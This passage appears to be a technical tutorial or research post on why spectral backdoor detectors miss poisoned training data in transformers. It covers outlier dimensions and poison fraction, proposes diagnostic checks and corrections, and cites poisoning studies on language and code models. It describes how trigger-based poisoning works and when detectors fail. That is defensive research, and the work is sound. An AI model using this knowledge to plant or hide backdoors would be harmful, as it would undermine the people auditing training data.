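Chen and colleagues used high poison fractions, between about 10% and 33% in most tests. The fraction made a large difference when they clustered raw images of digits instead of a network's activations. The F1 score, which combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, was 16% with 10% poison and 86% with 33%. The trigger and the type of image were the same, but ε(1 − ε) rose from 0.09 to 0.22.

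A detector can also fail on image classifiers because the poisoned images' activations are shifted only slightly from the clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral detector removed 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. It caught about half of the poisoned images for the best pair of classes and none for most pairs. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so in most pairs the poisoned images must have lain unusually close to the mean along the top direction. The paper attributes the failure to poor separation between the poisoned images and clean images of the target class, which can explain it without a large clean variance.

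### When the trigger moves an outlier dimension

The worked example assumed the shift was perpendicular to the outlier dimension. If the trigger changes the outlier dimension itself, the detector already measures along a useful direction. Suppose the shift has length 60 and lies entirely along the dimension with variance 400, where it equals three standard deviations. With a removal budget of 150, the detector would then catch about 70 of the 100 poisons. A shift of the same length along an ordinary coordinate would equal 60 standard deviations, yet the detector would catch only 3 poisons.

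Some transformers use outlier dimensions to make the kind of decision that a backdoor changes. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight language models to classify texts. They defined an outlier dimension as one with at least five times the average variance, and they measured variance using one vector per text, as a detector would. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions remained the largest after fine-tuning. The variance of its largest one averaged about 3,500, compared with 4.9 for BERT.

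Rudman and colleagues then classified the texts with a threshold on the largest outlier dimension alone. On film-review sentences, this gave 91.7% accuracy for GPT-2, almost the same as the full model's 91.8%. BERT's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 77.6%, and RoBERTa's from 94.4% to 63.9%. A trigger that reverses GPT-2's classification would therefore probably move its largest outlier dimension, but the same inference is much weaker for BERT and RoBERTa.

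Even in GPT-2, a detector may miss the poison when the trigger shifts the outlier dimension. The detector examines all texts labelled negative together, so if the trigger moves a positive review to a value typical of negative reviews, the poisoned review looks like the clean ones in that dimension. It stands out only if the trigger moves it too far or not far enough. Chen and colleagues expect poisoned examples to keep features of their original class, which would make them easier to detect, but Rudman and colleagues did not test backdoored models, so their results don't show whether this happens in the outlier dimension.

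Analysing each label separately also removes the part of an outlier dimension's variance that comes from the difference between labels. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold accuracy of 91.7% implies that this part is about two thirds of the variance. The remaining third could still be very large. If the same fraction applied to GPT-2's average of 3,500, about 1,200 would remain, three times the outlier variance in the worked example.

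### Why larger datasets make detection harder

Attackers don't seem to need more poison when the training set grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 250 such documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

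Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. For a given number of poisons, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. The attacker can therefore keep the number of poisons fixed while ε falls almost in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

The effect on a detector depends on whether there is an outlier dimension. The following table assumes 250 poisons, all examined in one group, 768 coordinates with variance 1, and a shift along an ordinary coordinate. The third column gives the smallest shift that begins to turn the top singular vector towards the poison, and the last gives the shift needed to overtake one outlier dimension with variance 400.

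| Clean examples | ε | Shift needed without an outlier | Shift needed with an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 3.4 | 130 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 5.9 | 400 |

When no outlier dimension is present, adding clean data dilutes the poison but also reduces the noise in the estimated covariance, so with a hundred times as much clean data, detecting the poison requires a shift less than three times as long. An outlier dimension's variance is real, so more data doesn't reduce it, and the required shift grows with the square root of the number of examples.

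Examining each label or task separately raises ε again if all the poison falls into one group.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show the effect of rare poison in a language model whose training with human feedback had included poisoned data. They recorded activations just before the model's reply to 313 harmful prompts and 313 similar harmless ones, then added triggered copies of the harmful prompts. The first two principal components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10. The model was the same in both cases, but the factor ε(1 − ε) was about 14 times smaller with 10 triggered prompts. These prompts were new inputs rather than training examples, but the covariance formula applies to both.

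The same paper cites AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) for finding concepts in a model's activations. On AxBench, the F1 score of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 when half the examples contained the concept to 0.038 when 1% did. Part of this drop is expected, because the same false-positive rate lowers precision more when fewer examples contain the concept. Neither result shows which direction the method found instead of the intended one.

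### What has been measured in transformers

Clean transformers often have directions with more variance than a poison shift would be likely to add. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance between tokens in the middle layers of ten language models. They attribute this to massive activations. When they left out the first token of each text, the share in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97% to 3%. This supports the earlier explanation that the conflicting results on Llama models come from the choice of tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token.

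The top component's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94% in two earlier layers and 11% in the last. The problem also occurs in vision transformers. In DINOv2-base, the top component held 96% of the variance between image patches. Adding registers, extra tokens that take over the massive activations, reduced this to about 4%.

These shares imply how large a shift the poison would need to produce. If 97% of the clean variance in a detector's input lay in one direction and ε was 2%, a shift perpendicular to that direction would have to be about 7 times as long as the typical distance of a clean example from the mean. If the top direction held only 3% of the variance, 1.2 times that distance would be enough. However, like the earlier measurements, the shares Delisle and Tan report describe variation between tokens rather than between texts.

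Studies of poisoned code models also report that the top singular vector can fail to separate the poison, but they offer explanations other than outlier dimensions. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that this vector alone was not always enough, and attributes this to triggers that change the structure of a program and so affect many directions at once. Any one shift of the mean still has only one direction, but if different triggers produce different shifts, the added variance is spread over several directions and each is easier to miss.

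*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the detector on transformers for code. In one attack, the trigger was randomly generated code that didn't affect the program, and 5% of the training data was poisoned. After the usual settings were used to remove suspected examples and the model was retrained, the attack still succeeded every time. Better settings cut its success rate to 4.3%, so the activations must have contained a usable signal that the usual settings missed. But Le and colleagues varied the number of directions, the model that supplied the activations and the share of data removed, so this comparison alone does not show that an unsuitable top direction caused the failure.

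In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the best F1 score for poisoned examples was only 0.34, even with 20% poison. That score came from the transformer CodeT5+, where detection improved as the poison fraction rose, as the covariance formula predicts. CodeBERT's activations did not effectively separate poisoned examples from clean ones. These attacks used no explicit trigger, so the poison may simply have caused only a small shift in the activations.

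No published study appears to have measured both how closely the top singular vector of a poisoned transformer's activations aligns with its outlier dimensions and how many poisoned examples the detector missed. The claim that outlier dimensions cause detectors to fail in transformers is therefore inferred from the covariance formula and measurements on clean models. The failures in code models are consistent with this claim, but they could also occur because the poison shifts activations only slightly or is spread over several directions.

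## How to tell which direction a detector has found

Both detectors flag examples even when the data contains no poison. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the spectral detector flagged 10% of an entirely clean dataset, and one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of it. A user therefore needs to find out what the direction behind a ranking represents before discarding any examples. Wehbi and colleagues assume that the trigger creates the dominant direction, and the five checks below test that assumption. Checks 1 to 3 require only the activations already extracted, check 4 requires trusted data, and check 5 requires another training run.

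The calculations continue the earlier example, in which 5,000 texts share one label, 100 of them are poisoned, and each activation vector has 768 coordinates. One coordinate is an outlier dimension with variance 400, and the rest have variance 1. The poison shifts activations by 6 along one of the ordinary coordinates.

### Check 1: the coordinates of the top singular vector

The top singular vector v has length 1, so the squares of its coordinates (its squared loadings) add up to 1. The largest squared loading is the share of v that lies along a single coordinate. The participation ratio, 1/Σvᵢ⁴, is roughly the number of coordinates that make up the direction. If v lies along one coordinate, the sum of fourth powers is 1 and so is the ratio. If v is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each squared loading is 1/768, so the fourth powers add up to 768 × 1/768² = 1/768 and the ratio is 768.

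A direction that reflects only noise has a ratio below 768, because its loadings differ by chance. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the coordinates of an unstructured vector as normally distributed. Their average fourth power is then three times what it would be if they were all equal in size, which lowers the ratio to about 256.

| Top singular vector | Largest squared loading | Participation ratio |
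|---|---|---|
| One coordinate only | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier dimension, as estimated from the example | 0.9996 | 1.001 |
| Poison direction, if the example had no outlier dimension | 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Random direction | about 0.014 | about 256 |
| Even spread over all coordinates | 0.0013 | 768 |

A low ratio identifies a coordinate but not the reason it varies. In the third row, the ratio is only 3.1 even though the detector has found the poison, because the trigger acts through one coordinate. A trigger can also move an outlier dimension, in which case the detector is right to select that dimension.

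A high participation ratio doesn't rule out a harmless cause either. Suppose half of the texts are in one language and half in another, and the two groups' means differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. This raises the variance of each coordinate by only 0.06, so none of them stands out. But the means are 13.9 apart, which adds 48 to the variance along the line joining them, compared with 0.71 from the poison. Without an outlier dimension, the detector would sort the texts by language, and the direction it found would have a participation ratio close to 768.

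Other fields already use this measure. *Collective Correlations of Brodmann Areas fMRI Study with RMT-Denoising* (2013) reports a ratio of 34.4 out of a possible 41 for the main pattern of correlation between brain regions, so nearly all regions contributed to it. The case for applying the measure to a backdoor detector's direction rests on the mathematics rather than on a published test.

Definitions also differ. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* uses the fourth root of the ratio given here. For 768 coordinates, that root ranges only from 1 to 5.3. Chakraborty and colleagues' participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is distributed over the principal components. A low value means that a few directions hold most of the variance, but each direction may involve hundreds of coordinates.

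### Check 2: harmless properties of the examples

The next step is to compare each example's position along v with properties unrelated to an attack, such as text length, average token frequency, and the pooled token's position and identity. For a categorical property such as token identity, the user can calculate how much of the variance along v lies between categories.

The comparison should use the projection before squaring. In the earlier example where text length alone determines the ranking, the squared score falls and then rises as length increases, so its rank correlation with length is about −0.03. The unsquared projection has a rank correlation with length of exactly 1 or −1, depending on the arbitrary sign of v.

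Timkey and van Schijndel made a similar comparison for single coordinates. For each of four transformers, they plotted the highest-variance coordinate in a late layer, separating tokens in first position, full stops and all other tokens. In all four models, the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops, to the first position or to both. A user can draw the same plot for the projection onto v.

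In their study of poisoned code models, Le and colleagues compared the lengths of the poisoned programs that the detector caught and those it missed. At 5% poison, the missed programs were longer on average with CodeBERT's activations (164 tokens against 126) but shorter with CodeT5's (44 against 59). Length may therefore affect the ranking differently between models, but the comparison doesn't establish that length determined the ranking, because it covers only a sample of programs and leaves out the clean ones that the detector passed.

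A strong correlation can also come from the attack, since inserting a trigger makes a text longer. To distinguish the two explanations, the user can recalculate the correlation without the flagged examples. The correlation should largely disappear if a small group of poisoned texts produced it, but most of it should remain if it comes from variation among clean texts.

### Check 3: clipping the highest-variance coordinates

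The user can test whether the ranking depends on the coordinate with the highest variance by clipping that coordinate, which replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself, and rerunning the detector. The ranking didn't depend on the coordinate if the flagged set hardly changes, and did if the set changes completely. In the example, two unrelated sets of 150 out of 5,000 texts would share about 4 or 5 by chance.

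The clipping limit has to be tight. Clipping the outlier dimension at three ordinary standard deviations either side of its centre would still leave a variance of about 8.3, more than the 1.71 along the poison direction. Clipping at one ordinary standard deviation guarantees a variance of at most 1. The poison direction then has the largest variance, and the detector should catch well over 90 of the 100 poisoned texts.

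The user should clip one coordinate first, then two, then three, and keep the flagged set from each run. Clipping too few can miss the cause. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most influential coordinate from GPT-2's final layer, the remaining coordinates still explained 82% of the variation in similarity between tokens, compared with 23% after they removed three. In the example, the poisoned coordinate has the second-highest variance, so clipping too many can remove the poison signal.

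Timkey and van Schijndel's experiment is a precedent for the method, but it measured similarities between tokens in clean models. If clipping a coordinate changes the set of flagged examples, the change doesn't show which set contains the poison. The original set is the better one if the trigger acts through the clipped coordinate, so the user should read a sample from both.

### Check 4: a comparison with trusted data

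If trusted data of the same kind is available, the user can train a second model on it and compare the two models' top singular vectors by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a value of about 0.03, so 0.9 means the direction exists without the suspect data. A low value means the direction is new, but the cause could be either poison or a difference in topic or style between the two datasets.

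Both models must start from the same checkpoint, because different random starts can put the same variation in different coordinates. Clean directions with similar variances, as in Tran and colleagues' bird class, can also swap order or mix, so it is safer to test whether v lies within the span of the trusted model's first few directions. Tran and colleagues compared singular values with and without poison, but not the directions.

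For a fine-tuned model, it takes less work to compare with the original checkpoint. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for coordinates of the hidden state with unusually large attention weights. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 stood out in the query weights of all 32 layers. It is also one of the model's two coordinates with massive activations. If v lies along a coordinate that already stands out in the original checkpoint, fine-tuning on the suspect data did not create the outlier, although a trigger could still shift activations along that coordinate.

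A simpler test needs only a few hundred trusted examples and no second model. The user passes them through the suspect model and measures their variance along v. In the example it would be about 400, as in the suspect data, so the poison cannot be the cause. A slightly lower variance in the trusted examples is only weak evidence of poison, because v is the direction that varies most in the suspect data, partly by chance. Even with pure noise, the variance would fall from about 1.94 in the suspect data to 1 in the trusted examples.

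### Check 5: planted poisons

The most direct check is to attack a copy of the dataset. The user adds a trigger to some examples, gives them a target label, retrains the model and counts how many of these planted poisons the detector catches within its removal budget. Retraining is necessary because a model that has never learned the trigger is not expected to amplify it.

The baseline for a detector's catch rate is the share of the class that its budget removes. Discarding 3% of the examples at random catches 3% of the planted poisons on average. If the detector catches 40 of 50 planted poisons, its estimated catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

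The number of planted poisons should match the smallest attack that the user wants to detect, because the variance they add is nearly proportional to their share of the data. A detector that finds 500 planted poisons may still miss 50. The planted examples can also determine the top direction and hide real poison that uses a different trigger, so the user should clean the original dataset with scores from the original model.

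Researchers test backdoor detectors on poison they planted themselves. A user can do the same with their own data, which tests the detector on the actual combination of model, layer and pooling, but only for the planted trigger. Le and colleagues found that a detector's catch rate only weakly predicts whether a backdoor survives retraining, so the user can also retrain without the flagged examples and check whether the planted trigger still works.

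### Three failures that look alike

When a detector misses the planted poisons, it may have found an outlier dimension instead, the poison signal may be weaker than the sampling noise, or the layer may not separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Two further tests help distinguish these cases.

One check is to split the data at random, compute the top singular vector of each half and compare them. In the example, both vectors would lie along the outlier dimension and have a cosine similarity above 0.99. If the top direction were only noise, the similarity would be about 0.03. Without the outlier dimension, a poison shift of 6 would give a similarity of about 0.27, and a shift of 10 would give about 0.8.

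The other uses the known labels of the planted poisons. The user divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, draws a line from the clean mean to the mean of half the planted poisons, and checks whether the other half is separated from the clean examples along that line.

| Test | An outlier dimension won | The signal is below the noise | The layer does not separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top directions of two random halves | Agree | Differ | May agree or differ |
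| Line fitted to known poisons | Separates the rest | Separates the rest | Does not |
| Clipping the outlier dimension | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |
| More data with the same poison fraction | Does not help | Helps | Does not help |

*Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) derives the number of examples below which noise completely hides a direction. Suppose the data has variance σ² in every direction and an additional variance β in one. The top singular vector carries information about that direction only if the number of examples exceeds dσ⁴/β², where d is the number of coordinates. For poison, β is ε(1 − ε)|Δ|². With a shift |Δ| of 4 and a poison fraction ε of 2%, β is 0.31, so the detector needs about 7,800 examples, more than the 5,000 here. The squared cosine between its top direction and the poison direction would be 0.18 with 10,000 examples and 0.8 with 50,000.

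Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction, so these thresholds are approximate. Dewage and colleagues found that a noise threshold from the same theory was also imperfect for attention weights. When they removed 7,013 components below it from LLaMA-3-8B, the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing. Comparing two halves doesn't depend on such a threshold.

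Failures can also occur together. If the poison shift in the example were 4 instead of 6, the detector would find a noise direction after the outlier dimension was clipped. The flagged set would change but contain hardly more poison than before.

The usual example of a layer that does not separate poison is the failure described earlier from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. That experiment used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and is now mainly of historical interest. The attack makes almost invisible changes to images of the target class so that their activations resemble those of triggered images from another class. The poisoned images therefore have correct labels and no visible trigger. Even with the poisoned class specified, the detector caught none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of ten class pairs, and 8 and 55 in the other two.

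The paper's evidence that poor separation caused the failure is a plot of the activations for one pair of classes. This explanation is plausible because only the final layer was retrained, so the earlier layers could not learn to amplify the trigger. But the plot shows only two directions out of thousands, and the paper reports neither the clean variance nor a test with more images. An unhelpful top direction or sampling noise could also have contributed.

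*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* reports a more recent case, with the transformer CodeBERT. At 20% poison, the reported scores imply that the detector flagged about 120 of 1,200 training examples and that only about 4 of those were poisoned. Random choice would have found 24. The paper attributes the failure to CodeBERT's representations. A result so far below chance also suggests that the extremes of the top direction held some other kind of example, which the first two checks might have identified.

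When a layer does not separate the planted poisons, the user can try another one. Tran and colleagues found that their detector worked on many of the later layers of an image classifier, and they chose the layer where it removed the most poison on average. In language models, *DUP* (2025) found that layers that separate the ordinary classes more clearly are also better for detecting backdoors. The user can therefore shortlist layers by how well they separate those classes, without knowing the trigger.

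## Simple corrections: rescaling, clipping, and dropping or adding directions

If the checks show that an outlier dimension determines the ranking, the user can rescale or clip the activations before computing the top singular vector, or drop or add directions in the score. These corrections take a few lines of code and need no trusted data. But they can remove the poison signal, depending on the poison fraction ε and on how many coordinates the poison shifts.

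The calculations below continue the example of 5,000 texts, 100 of them poisoned, each represented by 768 coordinates. One outlier dimension has variance 400, and a poison shift of 6 raises the variance of one ordinary coordinate from 1 to 1.71.

### Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated over the group the detector examines. Every coordinate then has variance 1, so no single coordinate can dominate the top singular vector. The rest of the spectral detector is unchanged.

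In the example, standardising hides the poison as well as the outlier dimension. The standard deviation already includes the poison's contribution, so dividing by it reduces the variance of the poisoned coordinate from 1.71 to 1. No coordinate then stands out, and the detector finds only noise. A shift across many coordinates is easier to detect after standardising, because it makes them vary together and standardising doesn't change correlations.

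For the same reason, standardisation misses an outlier direction that runs across many coordinates. If a direction with variance λ is spread evenly over m coordinates, each coordinate has variance 1 + (λ − 1)/m. After scaling, the variance along the direction is λ divided by this coordinate variance. The table applies this formula separately to the outlier direction and the poison direction, which have variances of 400 and 1.71 before scaling.

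| Coordinates that the direction covers | Outlier direction after scaling | Poison direction after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.69 |
| 768 | 263 | 1.70 |

Standardisation therefore works best when the outlier occupies one coordinate and the poison is spread over many. With this many texts, the top singular vector carries information about the poison only if the variance along the shift exceeds about 1.39, so the shift must cover at least four coordinates. Even two outlier coordinates are too many if they rise and fall together, because their common direction still has a variance of 2 after standardisation. The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B may behave this way. Full whitening also removes such correlations, but it requires estimating the whole clean covariance.

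Dividing each coordinate by its interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, helps keep a shift along one coordinate visible. In the example, 2% poison widens this range by only about 2%, so the poisoned coordinate still has a variance of about 1.63 after rescaling. This protection disappears when poison makes up more than a quarter of the group, because the 75th percentile may then be a poisoned example.

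Outliers that appear in only a few texts also barely affect the interquartile range. If a coordinate has the value 1,000 in one text in 100 and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.6, dividing by the interquartile range leaves it with a variance of more than 27,000. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation would reduce the variance to 1.

### Replacing values with ranks

Another option is to replace the 768 values in each activation vector with their ranks within that vector, from 1 to 768. A massive activation of 2,557 then becomes 768, only one more than the rank of the next largest value. The ranks of one text don't depend on any other text, so poisoned examples can't influence the rescaling.

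However, an outlier dimension that is sometimes very high and sometimes very low alternates between the top and bottom ranks. In the example, its variance would still be about 2.9 times that of an ordinary coordinate, down from 400 times. The poisoned coordinate's advantage would shrink from 71% to about 4%, because its rank cannot exceed 768, however large the shift. Even a shift spread over all coordinates, which ranks preserve well, would have less variance than the outlier dimension.

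### Clipping large values

Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. It suits coordinates that are huge in a few texts and ordinary in the rest, such as those that respond to a full stop as the last token. Setting the limit at the edge of the ordinary range removes most of these coordinates' variance without changing their values in the other texts.

Clipping is less suitable for an outlier dimension that is large in almost every text. If the user clips every coordinate in the example at three ordinary standard deviations, the outlier dimension still has a variance of 8.3, while the poisoned coordinate's variance falls from 1.71 to 1.15. The limit halves the poison shift from 6 to 3, which cuts the variance it adds to a quarter. Clipping only the highest-variance coordinates, as in the earlier check, avoids this, but the user then has to decide how many to clip.

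That number differs widely between models. Across five classification tasks and several random seeds, Rudman and colleagues found 8 different outlier dimensions in GPT-2, 62 in BERT and 64 in RoBERTa. They also found that coordinates with higher variance tended to predict the label better on their own, although the largest outlier dimension was not always the best. On the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, thresholding BERT's largest outlier dimension gave 23% lower accuracy than the full model, while thresholding the fifth largest gave only 0.6% lower accuracy. Clipping the largest dimensions first may therefore remove coordinates that the model uses for its decision, along with any trace of a backdoor in them.

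There is also evidence from image classifiers that the poison itself may cause the unusually large values. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, observe that backdoor poisoning causes abnormally large activations. They limit the activations inside a trained network, using bounds learned from a small set of clean images, and this suppresses backdoors on CIFAR-10. This helps repair a model, but clipping activations before looking for poison could remove the signal needed to detect it.

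### Dropping the top directions

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) corrects word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers, by subtracting their mean and then removing their projections onto the top D principal components. Mu and Viswanath recommend setting D to about d/100, where d is the number of coordinates. For 300-coordinate vectors, they removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, two widely used sets of word vectors. The top components largely encoded word frequency, and removing them improved sentence-similarity scores by 4% on average over 21 datasets.

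A user can adapt this to detection by removing the first D directions and scoring examples on the next one. Unlike standardisation, this also removes an outlier direction spread across many coordinates. In the example, the poison direction has the second-largest variance, so D = 1 works but D = 2 removes the poison too. The d/100 rule gives a D of 7 or 8 for 768 coordinates and about 41 for 4,096.

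The right value of D also depends on the poison fraction ε. Suppose the poison shift were 60 instead of 6. At ε = 2%, the poison would add a variance of 71, so the outlier dimension would still be the top direction and D = 1 would remove it. Once ε passed about 13%, the poison would add more than 400 and become the top direction. D = 1 would then remove the poison and keep the outlier dimension. The poison was also the top direction in the image classifiers of Tran and colleagues.

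### What similarity scores show about these corrections

Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardisation, all-but-the-top and ranks on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The measure was again agreement with human similarity judgements, not poison detection. They used 4,577 pairs of words and represented each word by its average activation over 200 to 500 sentences.

Standardisation gave the best results, improving agreement in every layer except the early layers of BERT. Using ranks helped in all layers of all models, though often less. All-but-the-top, with seven components removed, was generally effective but performed poorly in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of components gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's final layer.

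These results show that standardisation can uncover information that rogue dimensions obscure. But word meaning affects every vector in the test, whereas poison may affect only one in a hundred. The test also used pre-trained models that had not been fine-tuned on a task, while a detector examines a model trained on the suspect data.

That difference can reverse the effect of dropping directions. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, measured how well sentence similarity scores from BERT and RoBERTa matched human ratings before and after fine-tuning on this task. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100.

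| Model | All directions | Top 12 removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pre-trained | 54.1 | 69.2 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa, pre-trained | 34.0 | 66.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.1 | 79.7 |

In fine-tuned BERT, removing the 700 directions with the least variance did less damage than removing the 12 with the most. Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that fine-tuning concentrates information about the task in the high-variance directions. The experiment involved no poison, but if a backdoor behaves like the rest of what the model learns in fine-tuning, part of its signal may lie in those directions too. Removing the top 12 still did little damage, so the remaining directions must also contain most of the information about the task.

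### Scoring on several directions

Instead of guessing which direction to discard, the user can keep several. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* replaces the projection on the top singular vector with the length of the projection on the first k:

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖

Here R(x) is the activation of example x, R̂ is the mean, and the rows of V are the first k singular vectors. With k = 1, the ranking matches the original detector's. The paper recommends k = 10 as a compromise between computation and performance, although adding directions did not always increase the share of poisoned examples caught. Its experiments used two older architectures for code rather than transformers.

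This score adds the squared projections without rescaling them, so an outlier dimension inside the first k still contributes far more than the others. In the example, k = 2 includes the poison direction, but the poison shift adds only about 36 to the squared score, while the outlier dimension alone adds about 400 on average. With a removal budget of 150, the detector still catches only about 3 of the 100 poisons. Dividing each projection by its standard deviation before squaring would let the detector catch most of them.

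Top-k scoring helps much more when the shift is large but the poison is rare. With k = 1, as shown earlier, the detector misses even a shift of 100. With k = 2, nearly every poisoned text gets a squared score above 9,000, which practically no clean text reaches, and the detector catches all the poisoned texts.

### The largest test of k

Le and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence in their study of code models, which also appeared as *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* The models summarised each Python function in a sentence. The poisoned functions contained a trigger, and their summaries were replaced with the same sentence, which described the function as loading safely from disk.

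The attacks used three types of trigger. A fixed trigger inserts the same piece of inactive code every time, a grammatical trigger generates a different piece at random, and an adaptive trigger depends on the function it modifies. Each type poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, and without a defence all nine attacks succeeded every time.

For each attack, Le and colleagues tried seven values of k between 1 and 50, activations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. This gave 28 detector settings per attack and 252 in all. They judged each setting by retraining the model and measuring attack success after defence. In their version of this measure, they also ran the detector on test inputs and counted an attack as successful only if the detector missed the input, so the result can be lower than the success rate of the retrained model alone.

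At 1% poison, attack success after defence averaged 97.8% with k below 10 and 10.8% with k of 10 or more. At higher poison rates, small values of k did slightly better. With 5% poison and k = 3, the average was 39% for CodeT5 activations and 58% for CodeBERT. With 10% poison, the best averages, at k = 2, were still 71% and 74%.

Each cell of the next table gives attack success after defence, first with the usual choice, k = 10, and then with the best setting that Le and colleagues found for each attack.

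| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The results for the best settings are optimistic, because Le and colleagues chose those settings after seeing which attacks survived. A user facing an unknown attack couldn't do this. The removal budgets also make the three poison rates hard to compare. Removing 10% or 15% of the data discards 10 to 15 times as many examples as there are poisons when the poison rate is 1%, but only 1 to 1.5 times as many when it is 10%. At 1%, a poisoned example only has to rank in the top 10% or 15% of the data to be removed. The comparison between small and large k at 1% is still fair, because both used the same budgets.

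The user also has to choose k without knowing the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest looking for an unexpectedly high score on test data from the same source. With the grammatical trigger, the summary quality score rose from 17.5 to 18.0 at 1% poison, 21.5 at 5% and 25.6 at 10%, because the model reproduced the attacker's fixed sentence perfectly. A large rise would suggest a high poison rate and a small k. This works only if the test data contains a similar share of poison and the attacker's output is easy to predict.

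### Why more directions help when poison is rare

The results fit the covariance formula. For a given shift, poison adds about nine times as much variance at ε = 10% as at ε = 1%. At the lower rate, the first few directions may therefore reflect ordinary differences between programs, with the poison appearing only in later ones. In that case, a score includes the poison only if k is at least 10. At the higher rate, the poison probably appears among the first few directions, so adding more directions brings in mainly clean variation.

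*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* attributes the failure of small values of k to the complexity of the triggers. That may contribute, but small values also failed against the fixed trigger at 1%, which adds the same code to every program. The shift this trigger causes should lie mainly along one direction, so small values of k more likely failed because of that direction's position than because the shift was spread over many directions.

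Le and colleagues did not examine what the top directions represented or test whether outlier dimensions caused the failure. They compared program lengths at all three poison rates, including the 5% rate mentioned earlier. The table gives the average lengths in tokens under the adaptive trigger.

| Activations and poison rate | Poison caught | Poison missed | Clean code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
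| CodeBERT, 1% | 92 | 114 | 80 |
| CodeBERT, 5% | 126 | 164 | 107 |
| CodeBERT, 10% | 91 | 118 | 100 |
| CodeT5, 1% | 102 | 74 | 89 |
| CodeT5, 5% | 59 | 44 | 73 |
| CodeT5, 10% | 120 | 41 | 72 |

The missed programs were the longest group at every rate with CodeBERT and the shortest with CodeT5. With CodeT5, the missed programs contained about half to two thirds as many trigger insertions as the caught ones, so a weaker trigger could explain why they were missed. This explanation is less convincing for CodeBERT, where the missed programs contained more insertions than the caught ones. The ranking may have depended partly on length, but the comparison can't establish this.

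No choice of k can help if the poison barely changes the activations. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* replaced secure code with insecure code without adding a trigger. It also tested Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known insecure patterns. At 20% poison, Semgrep's F1 score was 0.70 and the best spectral result was 0.34, so the insecure code was easier to recognise in the text than in the activations. The paper does not report how the spectral scores changed with k, so other directions may have held a stronger signal.

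### Recall, clean share and attack success

Retraining a model for every detector setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare settings by recall, the share of the poison that the detector catches. Recall can be misleading when the amount of poison differs. For one attack on one of the older code models tested in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, the detector caught 96.7% of the poison at 5% poison, and attack success fell from 26% to 3%. At 10% poison, it caught 97.7%, but attack success fell only from 66% to 20%. About 1,250 poisoned examples remained at 10% poison, compared with about 850 at 5%.

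Le and colleagues propose using the clean share instead, which is the proportion of the remaining examples that are clean. If the detector removes a share r of the data, then

clean share = 1 − ε(1 − recall)/(1 − r)

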